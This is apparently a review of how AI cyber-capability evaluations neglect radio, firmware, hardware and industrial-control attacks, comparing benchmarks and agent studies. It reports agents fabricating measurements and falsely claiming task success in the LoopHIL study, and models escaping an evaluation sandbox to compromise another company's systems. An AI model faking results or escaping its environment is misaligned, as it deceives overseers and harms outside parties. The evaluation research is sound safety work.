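# Gaps in dangerous capability evaluations for radio, hardware and embedded systems tasks

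## How cyber capability tests work, and how radio and hardware tasks differ

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm. AI companies run these tests on their own models, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), often in a short window before a model's release. Tests of cyberattack capability usually target ordinary software, websites and computer networks. But there are also computers inside thermostats, cars, infusion pumps and waterworks, and an attack on one of these may involve a radio signal, the software inside the device or the design of a chip. Public tests of these kinds of attack are fewer and newer. It is an open question how well a model's score on a simulated company network predicts its performance on them.

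### Capability and uplift

A model may be dangerous because of what it can do alone or because of what it helps a person do. The first is capability in the narrow sense, and evaluators usually measure it with an agent, a language model that works in a loop of choosing actions, running tools and reading the results. The second is uplift, which is how much better, faster or more cheaply a person does a task with the model than without it. Evaluators measure uplift by comparing the results of a group of people who work with the model and a similar group who work without it.

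*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that evaluations should measure how much closer a model moves a particular actor to a specified harm. It describes the path to that harm as a ladder. A state or a criminal group already has some of the rungs (money, equipment, trained staff), and the model supplies some of the missing ones. On this view, a single score for the model is incomplete, and tests should compare novices, experts, organisations and states with and without the model.

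An agent's capability on its own and the uplift it gives a person differ more on hardware tasks than on software tasks. An agent that can't handle equipment scores zero on a task that requires opening a case and attaching a probe, but a beginner with a soldering iron may well finish it with the same model's help. Conversely, an agent may complete a task that a specialist could already do in an afternoon, which gives the specialist little uplift.

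Studies in biology suggest caution in inferring physical ability from written work, because gains from AI on written tasks may not carry over to the laboratory. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found no significant effect of AI on whether they completed a multistage task. The two studies set different tasks, so their results are not directly comparable, and the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025.

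### A software test, step by step

The simplest common format is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle that the agent solves by recovering a hidden string. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's own tests, Ghanem (2025) explained that the agent connects to a vulnerable server, exploits the weakness and returns the string, and the grading program checks whether the strings match. This makes grading easy and objective, but also all-or-nothing. Ghanem criticized that limitation and also complained that most of these puzzles run on Linux servers, that every machine is visible to every other, and that finding a string is a poor proxy for causing a real-world effect.

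A cyber range is a simulated network on which an agent can safely attempt a multi-step attack. The agent has to find a way in, establish a foothold, explore the network and move to other machines. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) argues that isolated puzzles typically do not require this sequence. One example of a cyber range is the one AISI calls "The Last Ones".

The agent must steal data from a protected internal database on an imitation company network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an attack chain of 32 steps in nine milestones. AISI estimated in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) that the whole chain would take a human about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network. Ghanem explained that the institute's ranges assumed initial access because attackers have many ways of getting it, and the institute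 wanted to know what an agent could do next.

The evaluators put the model in a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, instructions, memory and feedback. Here the scaffold was a standard loop of reasoning and acting, with access to Kali Linux, an operating system with preinstalled security-testing programs. The agent could use up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt, and the evaluators gave Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, ten attempts. AISI found that the model was still making progress as it approached the token limit, so a lower limit would have produced a lower score. Evaluators use the term elicitation for the tools, prompts, time and computing power they use to bring out a model's best performance. If a model fails a task after little elicitation, that is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

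Grading is by milestone, so an attempt that stalls halfway still produces a usable measurement. Claude Mythos Preview completed the full chain in three of its ten attempts, and AISI later reported six of ten for a newer version of the same model. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI would not conclude that the model could attack well-defended systems. AISI has since built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run.

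These tests are convenient to run because the target, the attacker's tools and the grader are all software on the evaluators' own servers. AISI builds its ranges from virtual machines (computers simulated inside other computers), which engineers can start, connect and wipe at will.

### Inside a connected device

A wireless thermostat has nearly all the parts that a physical test would have to deal with. It contains a temperature sensor, a small screen, a radio and an embedded system, which is a computer built into a device to do a fixed job. In this case, the job is to compare the room's temperature with the setting and call for heat. The computer runs firmware, which is software stored in the device that runs its hardware directly. On a laptop, an operating system stands between most programs and the hardware, but thermostat firmware often switches the chip's pins itself, so a mistake in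 it may cause a wrong voltage without ever producing an error message.

When the room gets cold, the thermostat sends a short radio message to a receiver on the boiler. Engineers often study such links with a software-defined radio (SDR), which processes signals in software and so can send and receive many kinds of signal. Protocols, which are layered on top of the raw signal, are the rules for when each device transmits and what each message means. Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and Zigbee are familiar protocol families. The thermostat may use one protocol to reach the boiler and another to reach the home router, and a third may carry settings between the manufacturer's servers and a phone app.

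The chip at the centre began as register-transfer level (RTL) code, a description of its logic from which the manufacturer makes the physical part. Some chips include a root of trust, a block that checks the device's software before it runs. Makers can usually fix a firmware mistake with an update. An update can sometimes work around a mistake in the chip's logic, but the mistake stays in every unit already sold.

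Factories and water plants use programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that read sensors and drive pumps, valves and motors. Much like a thermostat, a PLC compares a reading with a target and switches equipment in response, but its failures have larger consequences. Engineers call this class of equipment operational technology to distinguish it from office computers.

### Why physical tasks are hard to test

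An evaluator testing whether an agent can set up a working radio link between a thermostat and a boiler has no string to check for. Success means that the boiler's receiver switches on, which the agent cannot observe directly because it sees only its own code and the text its tools return. Shah, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *LoopHIL*, tested this situation with agents that built radio links on a real test bench. They counted a run as complete only if the agent's reported numbers met the thresholds and an independent check of the hardware confirmed them. They recorded any reported success that failed the check as an unsupported claim. Among the runs in which agents worked without the team's own framework, they found seven such claims, all from the two smallest models. A grader who relied on the agents' output files would have passed all seven runs.

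An engineer would observe the physical event with a spectrum analyser, which shows how strong a signal is at each frequency, and a logic analyser, which records when the voltage on a pin goes high or low. Shah and colleagues gave their agents both, along with an energy meter. They set the instruments to return measured features, such as the carrier frequency or the number of bit errors, because models struggle with long arrays of raw numbers. This is sensible, but it makes a poor score harder to interpret, because the cause could be a weak model or an awkward connection between the model and the instrument. Elicitation on a hardware test therefore includes bench engineering as well as prompts and token budgets.

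Hardware is also less well documented than software. Models learn from vast amounts of public code, and public security puzzles even come with published solutions, which Ghanem counted as a drawback for testers. Thermostat makers seldom publish their firmware's source code, and some chip manufacturers release manuals only under confidentiality agreements. On the *LoopHIL* bench, however, the prompts named the devices and described the wiring, and agents inside the framework could consult helper libraries and expert notes. That help suits a study of engineering assistance, but a sealed product full of unlabelled parts would be a different and probably harder test.

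Radio tasks also depend on precise timing. Shah and colleagues point out that code whose timer is off by half a percent compiles and runs without errors, yet the receiver rejects the message and no single device detects the fault. Their laboratory radio tolerates more timing error than their commercial receiver, so success with the first is not enough to show success with the second. An agent that needs seconds to choose its next action also cannot take part directly in a radio exchange that lasts a few milliseconds. It has to write code to handle the exchange and check the result afterwards.

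Evaluators can copy a virtual machine a hundred times and throw the copies away, but they have to buy thermostats, wire them up and restore them to a known state between attempts. This limits the number of runs. Shah and colleagues did 48, running six models on four tasks once under each of two conditions. *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) pooled 420 runs across five tasks, four feedback scenarios and seven models. It could do more because it used emulation, running a device's software on an ordinary computer that imitates the device, with simulated surroundings that respond identically every time. Repeating runs this way makes differences between models much easier to trust. But an emulator reproduces only the physics its programmers put into it, and they may leave out details like the half-percent timing error. The alternative is hardware-in-the-loop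 testing, in which the agent acts on a real device, often with the rest of the surroundings simulated.

Mistakes in hardware tests can also be permanent. An evaluator can restore a wiped test server from a copy, but a burnt-out circuit board has to be replaced. A faulty firmware update can leave a thermostat dead, and wrong commands to an industrial controller can wreck a motor. Radio tests can also affect others nearby, because an agent controlling an SDR can transmit, and the law limits the frequencies and power it may use. In *LoopHIL*, software outside the agent's control blocks any command that would break those limits before it reaches a device. Such precautions narrow what a test can measure, since an agent that cannot exceed a power limit cannot show whether it would have. Software tests can cause harm too. CSIS recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an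 internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face.

### The Defense Department's warning

Military testers have warned about attacks of this kind without referring to language models. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) tests US weapons and networks under realistic conditions and pays teams of friendly hackers to play the adversary in exercises. *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, the chapter on that work in its fiscal year 2023 report, stated that "relatively simple RF-enabled cyberattacks caused critical mission disruptions" during the year. In these radio-frequency (RF) attacks, a radio emission carries harmful data into a system. The chapter described effects on control systems and on data buses, the internal links over which the computers in an aircraft, ship or vehicle exchange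 messages. These are embedded systems, unlike the company networks of a typical cyber range.

The chapter gives no count of the disruptions. According to the chapter, the testers developed ways to replicate the effects of such attacks safely and insert them into aircraft flying in exercises, so "caused" may cover simulated effects as well as live ones. The word "simple" matters most for AI because, if simple attacks are enough, attackers may mainly lack knowledge of how radios and onboard computers fit together, which a model could supply.

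According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office still assesses radio-enabled cyber operations. It also held events on weaknesses in transponders, the radios that identify an aircraft to others. Many of these events focused on military and civil data links. The chapter on the programme does not repeat the 2023 language about critical disruptions.

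## What today's cyber evaluations cover

Few public cyber evaluations include targets like the control systems and data buses in the DOT&E report. Ten well-known suites (sets of tasks that evaluators run together) lean towards ordinary software, with some exceptions.

### Competition puzzles and known flaws

Early cyber evaluations used multiple-choice questions, and later ones borrowed challenges from hacking competitions, according to *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* by Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

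Two of the ten suites take all their challenges from existing competitions. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions, and NYU CTF Bench has 200 from CSAW, a yearly student contest. Both use six categories: cryptography, web, forensics, reverse engineering, binary exploitation and miscellaneous. Reverse engineering means working out what a compiled program does without its source code, and binary exploitation means taking control of such a program through a flaw in it.

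The reverse engineering puzzles are the closest these two suites come to embedded systems, because analyzing a device's firmware involves similar work. But the puzzles normally use programs for ordinary computers, which an agent can start, pause and inspect repeatedly. Firmware often runs on a different processor and depends on particular chips around it, so the puzzles test only part of what firmware analysis requires.

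Three other suites, including CyberGym and CVE-Bench, use flaws that people have already found in real software. CyberGym has 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects. The agent reads a description of a flaw and writes an input to trigger it, and the grader runs that input on the versions of the program from before and after the repair. CVE-Bench has 40 critical flaws in web applications, and the agent has to cause a specified kind of harm to a running copy of the application.

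BountyBench covers 25 real systems and 40 bug bounties, which are rewards that companies pay people for reporting flaws. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* that the benchmark has separate tasks for detecting, exploiting and patching a flaw. The bounties also give each success a rough market price, which few other suites offer.

### CAIBench and its robots

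*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, by Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), is the main exception among the public suites because it includes robotics tasks. It combines existing and new benchmarks into a collection of more than 10,000 items, nearly all of them multiple-choice questions. According to the paper's tables, 141 of the items are hands-on challenges, and 27 of those concern robots.

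The robots include mobile robots, self-driving warehouse vehicles and the mechanical arms that work beside people in factories. All contain embedded systems that drive motors. The challenges, however, run in Docker containers, which are isolated software environments on an ordinary computer. An agent can therefore attack a robot's software and network services, but the challenges don't involve moving a physical arm or checking what a motor did.

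The success rate on the robotics tasks was 22% (6 of 27). The team described robotics as AI's "blind spot" and said that the solved tasks were generally the more basic ones, such as those involving default passwords. Calling robotics a blind spot goes further than the evidence allows. The score comes from a single model, alias1, made by the team's own company, Alias Robotics. The same model solved 31% of the Cybench tasks it attempted, and with so few tasks a gap of nine percentage points could easily be chance. The paper gives no robotics score for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which led on Cybench with 46%, or for GPT-5. All these models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence of what a current model would do.

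On one multiple-choice security test, alias1 answered 89% of the questions correctly. The large gap between that score and its practical results is a good reason not to count the thousands of written questions as coverage of hands-on skills.

CAIBench also has ten contests in which agents defend their own services while attacking an opponent's. Two have industrial-sounding names, "hydrocore" and "reactorwatch". The techniques listed for them are attacks on web applications, databases, networks and operating systems, so success in either isn't evidence that an agent can attack or defend a plant's controllers.

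### Private scenarios and company networks

Like a cyber range, Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests a chain of steps rather than separate puzzles. According to *CyScenarioBench*, Irregular studies real incidents, extracts the decisions attackers faced and builds new environments around them. The targets are simulated company networks with web applications, login pages, internal wikis and monitoring tools. Simulated employees respond to attempts to deceive them, and some roles are warier than others. Some scenarios include recorded meetings, which the model receives as transcripts. Irregular mentions no devices, radio links or industrial machines among the targets, but it keeps the scenarios private so that models cannot learn them in advance.

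Irregular intends the suite to show how far a model could help a low-skilled attacker get through a whole operation, but its published scores are success rates for the model working alone. They measure the model's capability, and any conclusion about uplift for a beginner requires a further step.

Irregular's 22 Atomic Challenges are shorter. The company's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* lists three domains for them: simulated network attacks, vulnerability research and exploitation, and evasion (avoiding detection). Irregular also runs FrontierCyber, a separate suite that includes off-the-shelf hardware.

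The UK's AI Security Institute likewise has both short and long tests. The short ones are narrow, self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* lists reverse engineering and web exploitation among the skills they test, and acknowledges that they cover only some of the abilities a real attack needs. The institute does not give the total number of these tests. The long tests are cyber ranges, including The Last Ones and Zero Energy, which both imitate company networks.

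### The suites side by side

In the table, "yes" means that a suite covers that kind of target. "Indirect" means that it tests reverse engineering of ordinary programs, a skill that carries over to firmware. "Partly" refers to CAIBench's software-only robots. A dash means that the suite's stated categories do not include that kind of target. The suite may still contain such a task, since competition organisers sometimes file a recorded radio signal under "forensics" or "miscellaneous".

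| Suite | Size | What counts as success | Web | Software | Networks | Firmware | Radio | Chip hardware | Industrial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 tasks | Recovering a hidden string | yes | yes | – | indirect | – | – | – |
| NYU CTF Bench | 200 tasks | Recovering a hidden string | yes | yes | – | indirect | – | – | – |
| CyberGym | 1,507 flaws | An input that triggers the flaw | – | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
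| CVE-Bench | 40 flaws | A specified harm to a running application | yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| BountyBench | 25 systems, 40 bounties | Detecting, exploiting or patching a flaw | yes | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| CAIBench | 141 hands-on challenges, plus written questions | Hidden strings, contest points, correct answers | yes | yes | yes | indirect | – | – | partly |
| CyScenarioBench | 10 scenarios | Completing the attack scenario | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – | – |
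| Atomic Challenges | 22 challenges | Solving the challenge | – | yes | yes | – | – | – | – |
| AISI narrow tasks | Total not given | Exploiting the weakness | yes | yes | – | indirect | – | – | – |
| AISI company ranges | The Last Ones and Zero Energy | Completing the attack, with credit for steps in The Last Ones | – | yes | yes | – | – | – | – |

No row in the table has an entry for radio or chip hardware. The evaluations cover firmware only through a related skill, and industrial control only through imitation robots. The choice of evaluations affects this coverage. AISI's Cooling Tower range, which concerns an industrial plant, would fill one more cell in the last column, and FrontierCyber would add real devices.

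### How far software scores have risen

On the software side, the main difficulty is now finding tests that are hard enough. When Irregular introduced its CyScenarioBench tests, every model it had tried had failed to solve them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Irregular reported that its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

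The same model solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once. It succeeded on every attempt in two of the three domains, network attack simulation and vulnerability research. In the third, evasion, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for its predecessor. So even among ordinary software and network tasks, a model can improve greatly at one skill and barely improve at another.

AISI's narrow tasks have reached a similar limit. The institute summarises results on these tasks as a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend as well.

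The suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, success rates are too high for the institute to calculate a time horizon. The institute timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. That uncertainty affects the exact rate of progress more than the conclusion that the suite has become too easy.

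OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, an article by the technology company noze, the score fell to 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. On the harder ExploitGym, it was 42.4%. Older flaws may be easier because models' training data includes descriptions of them, or the new selection may be harder. Either way, the 100% applies to one fixed set of tasks and doesn't show mastery of exploitation in general.

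Results on the company ranges have changed fastest. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI reported that it finished an average of 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

### Zero Energy

AISI designed Zero Energy to be much harder. It spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In results that AISI announced on 1 December, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

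GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The two models therefore still differed in speed and cost, though no longer in success rate. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen before in its ranges. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that the team had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

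Besides the disabled safeguards, other conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The error makes it harder to say how the model would have done from the intended starting point. It does not explain why GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, since the model still had to get through a hardened network.

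The published descriptions of the range point to office computing, although its name might suggest a power station. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls the target an "enterprise network", the usual term for a company's internal computer systems. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, describes it as the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. That network could still include a laboratory instrument or a building controller, but neither description gives a reason to treat the result as a measurement of attacks on industrial equipment.

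### A survey of 100 papers on security agents

In addition to using benchmarks, researchers build security agents and test them on tasks of their own choosing. Nie and colleagues surveyed 100 peer-reviewed papers about such agents, published between January 2023 and March 2026, and sorted them by security task. They found that one of their broad areas, low-level artifact analysis, was comparatively undeveloped. This area covers work on material below the level of source code: compiled programs, malware, and protocols that an analyst has to reconstruct from observed traffic.

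By their count, vulnerability detection appears in 32% of the papers, automated attack exercises in 25%, and testing through web pages and other external interfaces in 21%. A paper can count towards several tasks, so the percentages do not add up to 100. Reverse engineering is among the less common tasks, each of which appears in no more than about a tenth of the papers. The team noted that smart contract auditing is heavily represented within vulnerability detection (smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain).

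The team's selection method probably makes device work look rarer than it is. The team searched for words for agents paired with words for security tasks, such as "penetration testing", "fuzzing" and "malware detection". None of the listed terms was "firmware", "embedded", "hardware" or "radio". The team cut the 108 search results to 48, followed citations in both directions until it had 144, and kept the 100 that met its final criteria. Following citations can recover some of what the search terms missed, but mostly in fields that cite one another.

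The team also left out papers available only as preprints, which are posted online before peer review. In a field this young, that rule removes some of the newest work, possibly including new hardware benchmarks.

Low-level artifact analysis is also only loosely related to radio and hardware. The category would include a paper about an ordinary Windows program without source code, while a paper about a chip's logic might not fit any of the survey's categories well. The percentages are shares of publications. They are reasonable evidence that researchers have paid less attention to compiled code than to source code and websites, but they can't show that agents are worse at analyzing it.

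### Why the suites lean towards software

Much of the pattern arises because evaluators can copy a test network and do several runs at once, whereas runs on a single hardware bench have to take turns. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy between 10 and 13 November. The twelve runs had a median length of 15.4 hours, too long to fit end to end into four days, so several must have run at the same time, each on its own copy of the network. At the median price, all twelve would have cost about $2,000.

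Automatic grading saves as much labour as copying does. In CAIBench's attack-and-defence contests, a program checks every 60 seconds that each team's services still work and awards points for captured strings and uptime. CyberGym also grades without a human judge, by comparing a program before and after its repair.

Evaluators also have a supply of ready-made tasks. All ten of CAIBench's cyber ranges come from public collections, where hobbyists and teachers post vulnerable machines for practice. Its basic puzzles have similar origins. An evaluator can download one of these machines and have a working test the same day, with its difficulty already roughly known.

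Scenarios built from scratch can still be skewed toward certain targets. Irregular starts from real incidents, so its suite will tend to reproduce the targets that past attackers chose and investigators documented. This is a sensible way to model the most likely attacks, but it is less suited to testing whether a model makes an unusual kind of attack newly practical, because there are few past incidents of that kind to copy.

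Software's cost advantage over hardware is smaller for the hardest ranges. Zero Energy took five months of expert work to build, and two models solved it the first time they tried. A hard range is still cheap to copy but no longer cheap to build, so a hardware bench may compare less badly on build cost than it once did.

AI companies may have tested more than the public suites suggest, including radio and firmware tasks. Irregular says that OpenAI and Anthropic use its evaluations, and it keeps its scenarios private. Companies also have reason to withhold the details of a successful attack on a device that people still use. Without published scores, outsiders cannot tell whether a model failed a radio or firmware test or was never given one.

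## Radio and signal processing tasks

In 2026, outside researchers published several radio tests for language models. Most measure whether an agent can build a working radio link, which is ordinary engineering. Others ask a model to interpret a recorded signal, and a few concern attacks over the air.

### From an intention to a signal

*From Intent to Air* (Lei, Sha et al., 2026) divides a job like using a laptop and a software-defined radio (SDR) to broadcast a short Bluetooth message that any nearby phone can read into three stages. Protocol planning turns the request into the exact fields, lengths and rates that the Bluetooth standard requires. Baseband synthesis turns those fields into a list of numbers that describes the radio wave. Hardware configuration loads the numbers into a particular radio and sets its frequency and power.

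A mistake at any stage can ruin the transmission, often without an error message. If the plan contains a wrong length field, the synthesis code may still produce a tidy list of numbers and the radio will transmit them, but the phone will discard what it receives. Lei and colleagues therefore model the chance of success as a product:

S = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the chances of getting the planning, the synthesis and the configuration right, and S is the chance that the whole transmission works. If each stage goes right 90% of the time, S is 73%. At 60% per stage, it is 22%.

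The multiplication is exact only if each p is the success rate on cases where the earlier stages succeeded. Scores from separate tests of the stages don't meet that condition. An agent that gets every stage right on the easy half of the tasks and every stage wrong on the hard half would score 50% on each of three separate tests. The formula would predict 12.5% overall, but the agent would succeed on half the tasks. An evaluator who wants the overall rate has to test the whole chain.

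Retrying helps a lot, provided that the system detects its mistakes. Lei and colleagues derive a stage's success rate, q, when the system can try again after a failure it has detected:

q = p × (1 − uʳ) / (1 − u)

In this formula, p is the success rate of a single attempt, u is the chance that an attempt fails and the system detects the failure, and r is the number of attempts allowed. With a 60% success rate and three attempts, a system that detects every failure completes a stage 94% of the time and three such stages in a row 82% of the time. If it detects only half of its failures, those rates fall to 74% and 41%. A compiler can detect many mistakes in code, but detecting a malformed signal requires a real or simulated receiver.

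### RadioBench

In June 2026, Lei and colleagues published RadioBench, which is meant to measure the whole chain. Its easiest level has 1,000 questions, split equally among protocols, signal processing, communication theory and hardware limits. The next level has 400 implementation cases, in which a model must turn explicit requirements into a real Wi-Fi or Bluetooth transmission. The hardest level has 200 cases with ambiguous requests or tight physical constraints.

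The questions are scored for accuracy. On the implementation cases, the team records whether the script runs without errors, whether the radio accepts the configuration, and whether a commercial receiver decodes the signal. The receivers are a Wi-Fi adapter and an ordinary smartphone, which will reject a signal that only looks right in a simulator. Each step requires the one before it, so no score can be higher than the previous one.

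The team's own system, RadioMaster, gives a model three aids: a searchable library of radio standards and manuals, a group of agents that handle the stages separately and retry failed steps, and a simulated radio link that checks each signal before transmission. The team removed the aids one at a time and also tested the model answering directly, without any of them. The table shows the results for the 400 implementation cases and accuracy on the questions. The last two columns show each score divided by the one before it.

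| System | Questions | Script runs | Radio accepts | Receiver decodes | Accepted, of scripts that ran | Decoded, of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 100% | 4% |
| Without the library | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 88% | 67% |
| Without the staged agents | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 84% | 75% |
| Without the simulated link | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 98% | 46% |
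| Full RadioMaster | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 97% | 93% |

With direct answering, about three quarters of the scripts fail to run. The radio accepts essentially all of the rest, but 96% of those produce a signal that the receiver can't decode. These undecodable signals lower the success rate more than the script failures do. The receiver would decode about 4% of cases if the model's scripts ran as often as RadioMaster's but its signals were no better, and 22% if its signals were as good as RadioMaster's but its scripts still ran only 24% of the time.

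Rounding makes these percentages rough, but it doesn't change where the failures occur. The published scores have only two decimal places, so a score of 0.01 on 400 cases could mean anything from two to six decoded signals.

Lei and colleagues trace the models' failures to overlooked dependencies between the settings in a standard, calls to functions that don't exist, and disregarded hardware limits. A software test would usually expose a nonexistent function because the call stops the script, but a script based on a misread standard can run without errors and still produce a signal that no receiver will accept.

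A question-only test would miss nearly all of the differences in how well systems produce usable signals. Direct answering scores 0.87 on the questions, ten points below the full RadioMaster system, but produces almost no usable signals. Three versions of RadioMaster all score 0.97 on the questions, but their signals are decoded at rates of 0.36, 0.44 and 0.79. The same caution applies to *WirelessBench* (2026), which grades agents' answers about wireless networks rather than their transmissions, and allows some numerical error.

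Rankings can change too. GPT-5.5 scored 0.69 when it answered the questions directly, the lowest of four models. But when RadioMaster used GPT-5.5, 0.80 of its signals were decoded, slightly more than with Qwen3.7-Max, DeepSeek V4 Pro or Claude Opus 4.8, whose rates ranged from 0.77 to 0.79. RadioMaster gave the models so much help that the choice of model made little difference.

### RadioMaster against coding agents and engineers

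Lei and colleagues compared RadioMaster with systems including Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They gave both agents access to MATLAB, an engineering program with ready-made Wi-Fi and Bluetooth functions, so that the agents could run and repair their scripts. With this access, 41% of Codex's scripts ran, up from 24% with direct answering, but no more than 2% of either agent's signals were decoded.

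Every coding agent in the comparison ran on Qwen3.7-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so this result does not show a failure of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. Using one base model is a fair way to compare scaffolds, but it doesn't show how Codex would have done with an OpenAI model. RadioMaster also had an advantage because the same team designed the system and the benchmark. It could debug a script ten times and regenerate a failed signal up to five times.

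The team also timed five engineers with radio experience on twenty cases, from the request to a decoded signal. Two worked unaided and three used Codex. RadioMaster was up to 28 times faster than the unaided engineers and up to 7 times faster than those using Codex. Both figures come from the most favourable pairing and compare average times, not success rates.

The engineers with Codex were also much faster than the unaided ones. This looks like uplift, but the groups had only two and three people, so one unusually slow engineer could explain much of the gap. All five already knew how to do the work, so the comparison can't show what a beginner could do with the same help.

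### Agents on a live radio bench

RadioMaster checks its signals in a simulator before it transmits. *LoopHIL*, an October 2026 study by Shah and colleagues, instead let agents work on real equipment and measure the results as they went. It has four tasks of increasing difficulty. The easiest is to transmit a carrier, a steady radio wave with no message on it. The next is to send and decode packets of data. The other two use backscatter, in which a small tag sends a message by changing how it reflects a radio wave from another source. In the hardest task, a commercial receiver has to accept 500 packets from the tag.

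The six models came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Without LoopHIL, each ran in its developer's own coding agent, connected to the bench. LoopHIL added tested tools and a series of checks that take their own measurements. The checks stop at the first failure and show the agent which device is probably at fault. In the retry formula, this raises the chance that an agent detects a failure. It also helps the agent choose what to fix.

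| Task | Completed without LoopHIL | Completed with LoopHIL | Unsupported claims without | Unsupported claims with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Packet link | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Backscatter | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Backscatter to a commercial receiver | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 | 1 |
| All tasks | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 24 (79%) | 7 | 4 |

With LoopHIL, the completion rate on the hardest task rose from 17% to 83%. The four larger models completed 12 of their 16 runs without LoopHIL and all 16 with it. Each cell in the results is a single run, so any one of them could be due to chance, but all six changes were improvements.

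Some of the improvement on the hardest task came from LoopHIL's tools for the commercial receiver, which the agents otherwise had to configure from scratch. The 83% therefore measures the performance of a model with a good set of tools. This is still relevant to risk because other people can build such tools, although they would have to do that work first.

More instruments did not always help. When the team let agents probe the tag's output directly in the simpler backscatter task, completion with LoopHIL rose from 67% to 83%, but without LoopHIL it fell from 50% to 33%. Only two of the agents without LoopHIL captured anything with the new instrument. One agent saw evidence that the tag's processor had stopped and blamed the wiring. In another variant, agents also had to reduce the tag's power use after getting the hardest task to work, and completion with LoopHIL fell from 83% to 17%. The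 extra work used up time, and changes that saved power could disturb the tag's timing enough for the receiver to reject its packets.

### Unsupported claims

The seven unsupported claims came from two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which completed one of their eight combined attempts without LoopHIL and falsely reported success on the rest. In some runs the agent wrote the expected answer into its results, and in others it generated the "measurement" in software or reported a value that no measurement could have produced. The four larger models also failed four times without LoopHIL, but none of those failures involved an unsupported claim.

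If the team had accepted the agents' reports, the small models would have scored eight out of eight, while the larger ones completed 12 of 16. Without LoopHIL, the overall rate would have been 83% instead of 54%. With LoopHIL, it would have been 96%, so the framework's benefit would have looked about half as large as it was.

With the framework, unsupported claims fell to four, again all from the two small models. Its checks could identify the faulty device for a model, but the small models often repeated the same mistake. It is too early to conclude that larger models don't make such claims. In three runs of the power-saving variant, the agent reported power figures it had never measured, and in another it reported a saving although the tag's power use had risen.

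False reports make a weak model look dangerous in a dangerous capability evaluation. They could also hide a real difference between models, as they nearly did here.

### Why the two baselines differ

Without special help, agents decoded at most 2% of signals in RadioBench but completed 54% of runs in *LoopHIL*. The gap is too large to be explained by chance, but the studies differ in several ways at once.

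The tasks explain part of the difference. Every implementation case in RadioBench requires a signal that follows the Wi-Fi or Bluetooth standard closely enough for a commercial device to accept it. Three of the four *LoopHIL* tasks have no such requirement, and an agent can decode the signal with its own software. The fourth, which uses a commercial receiver, had the lowest baseline, at 17%.

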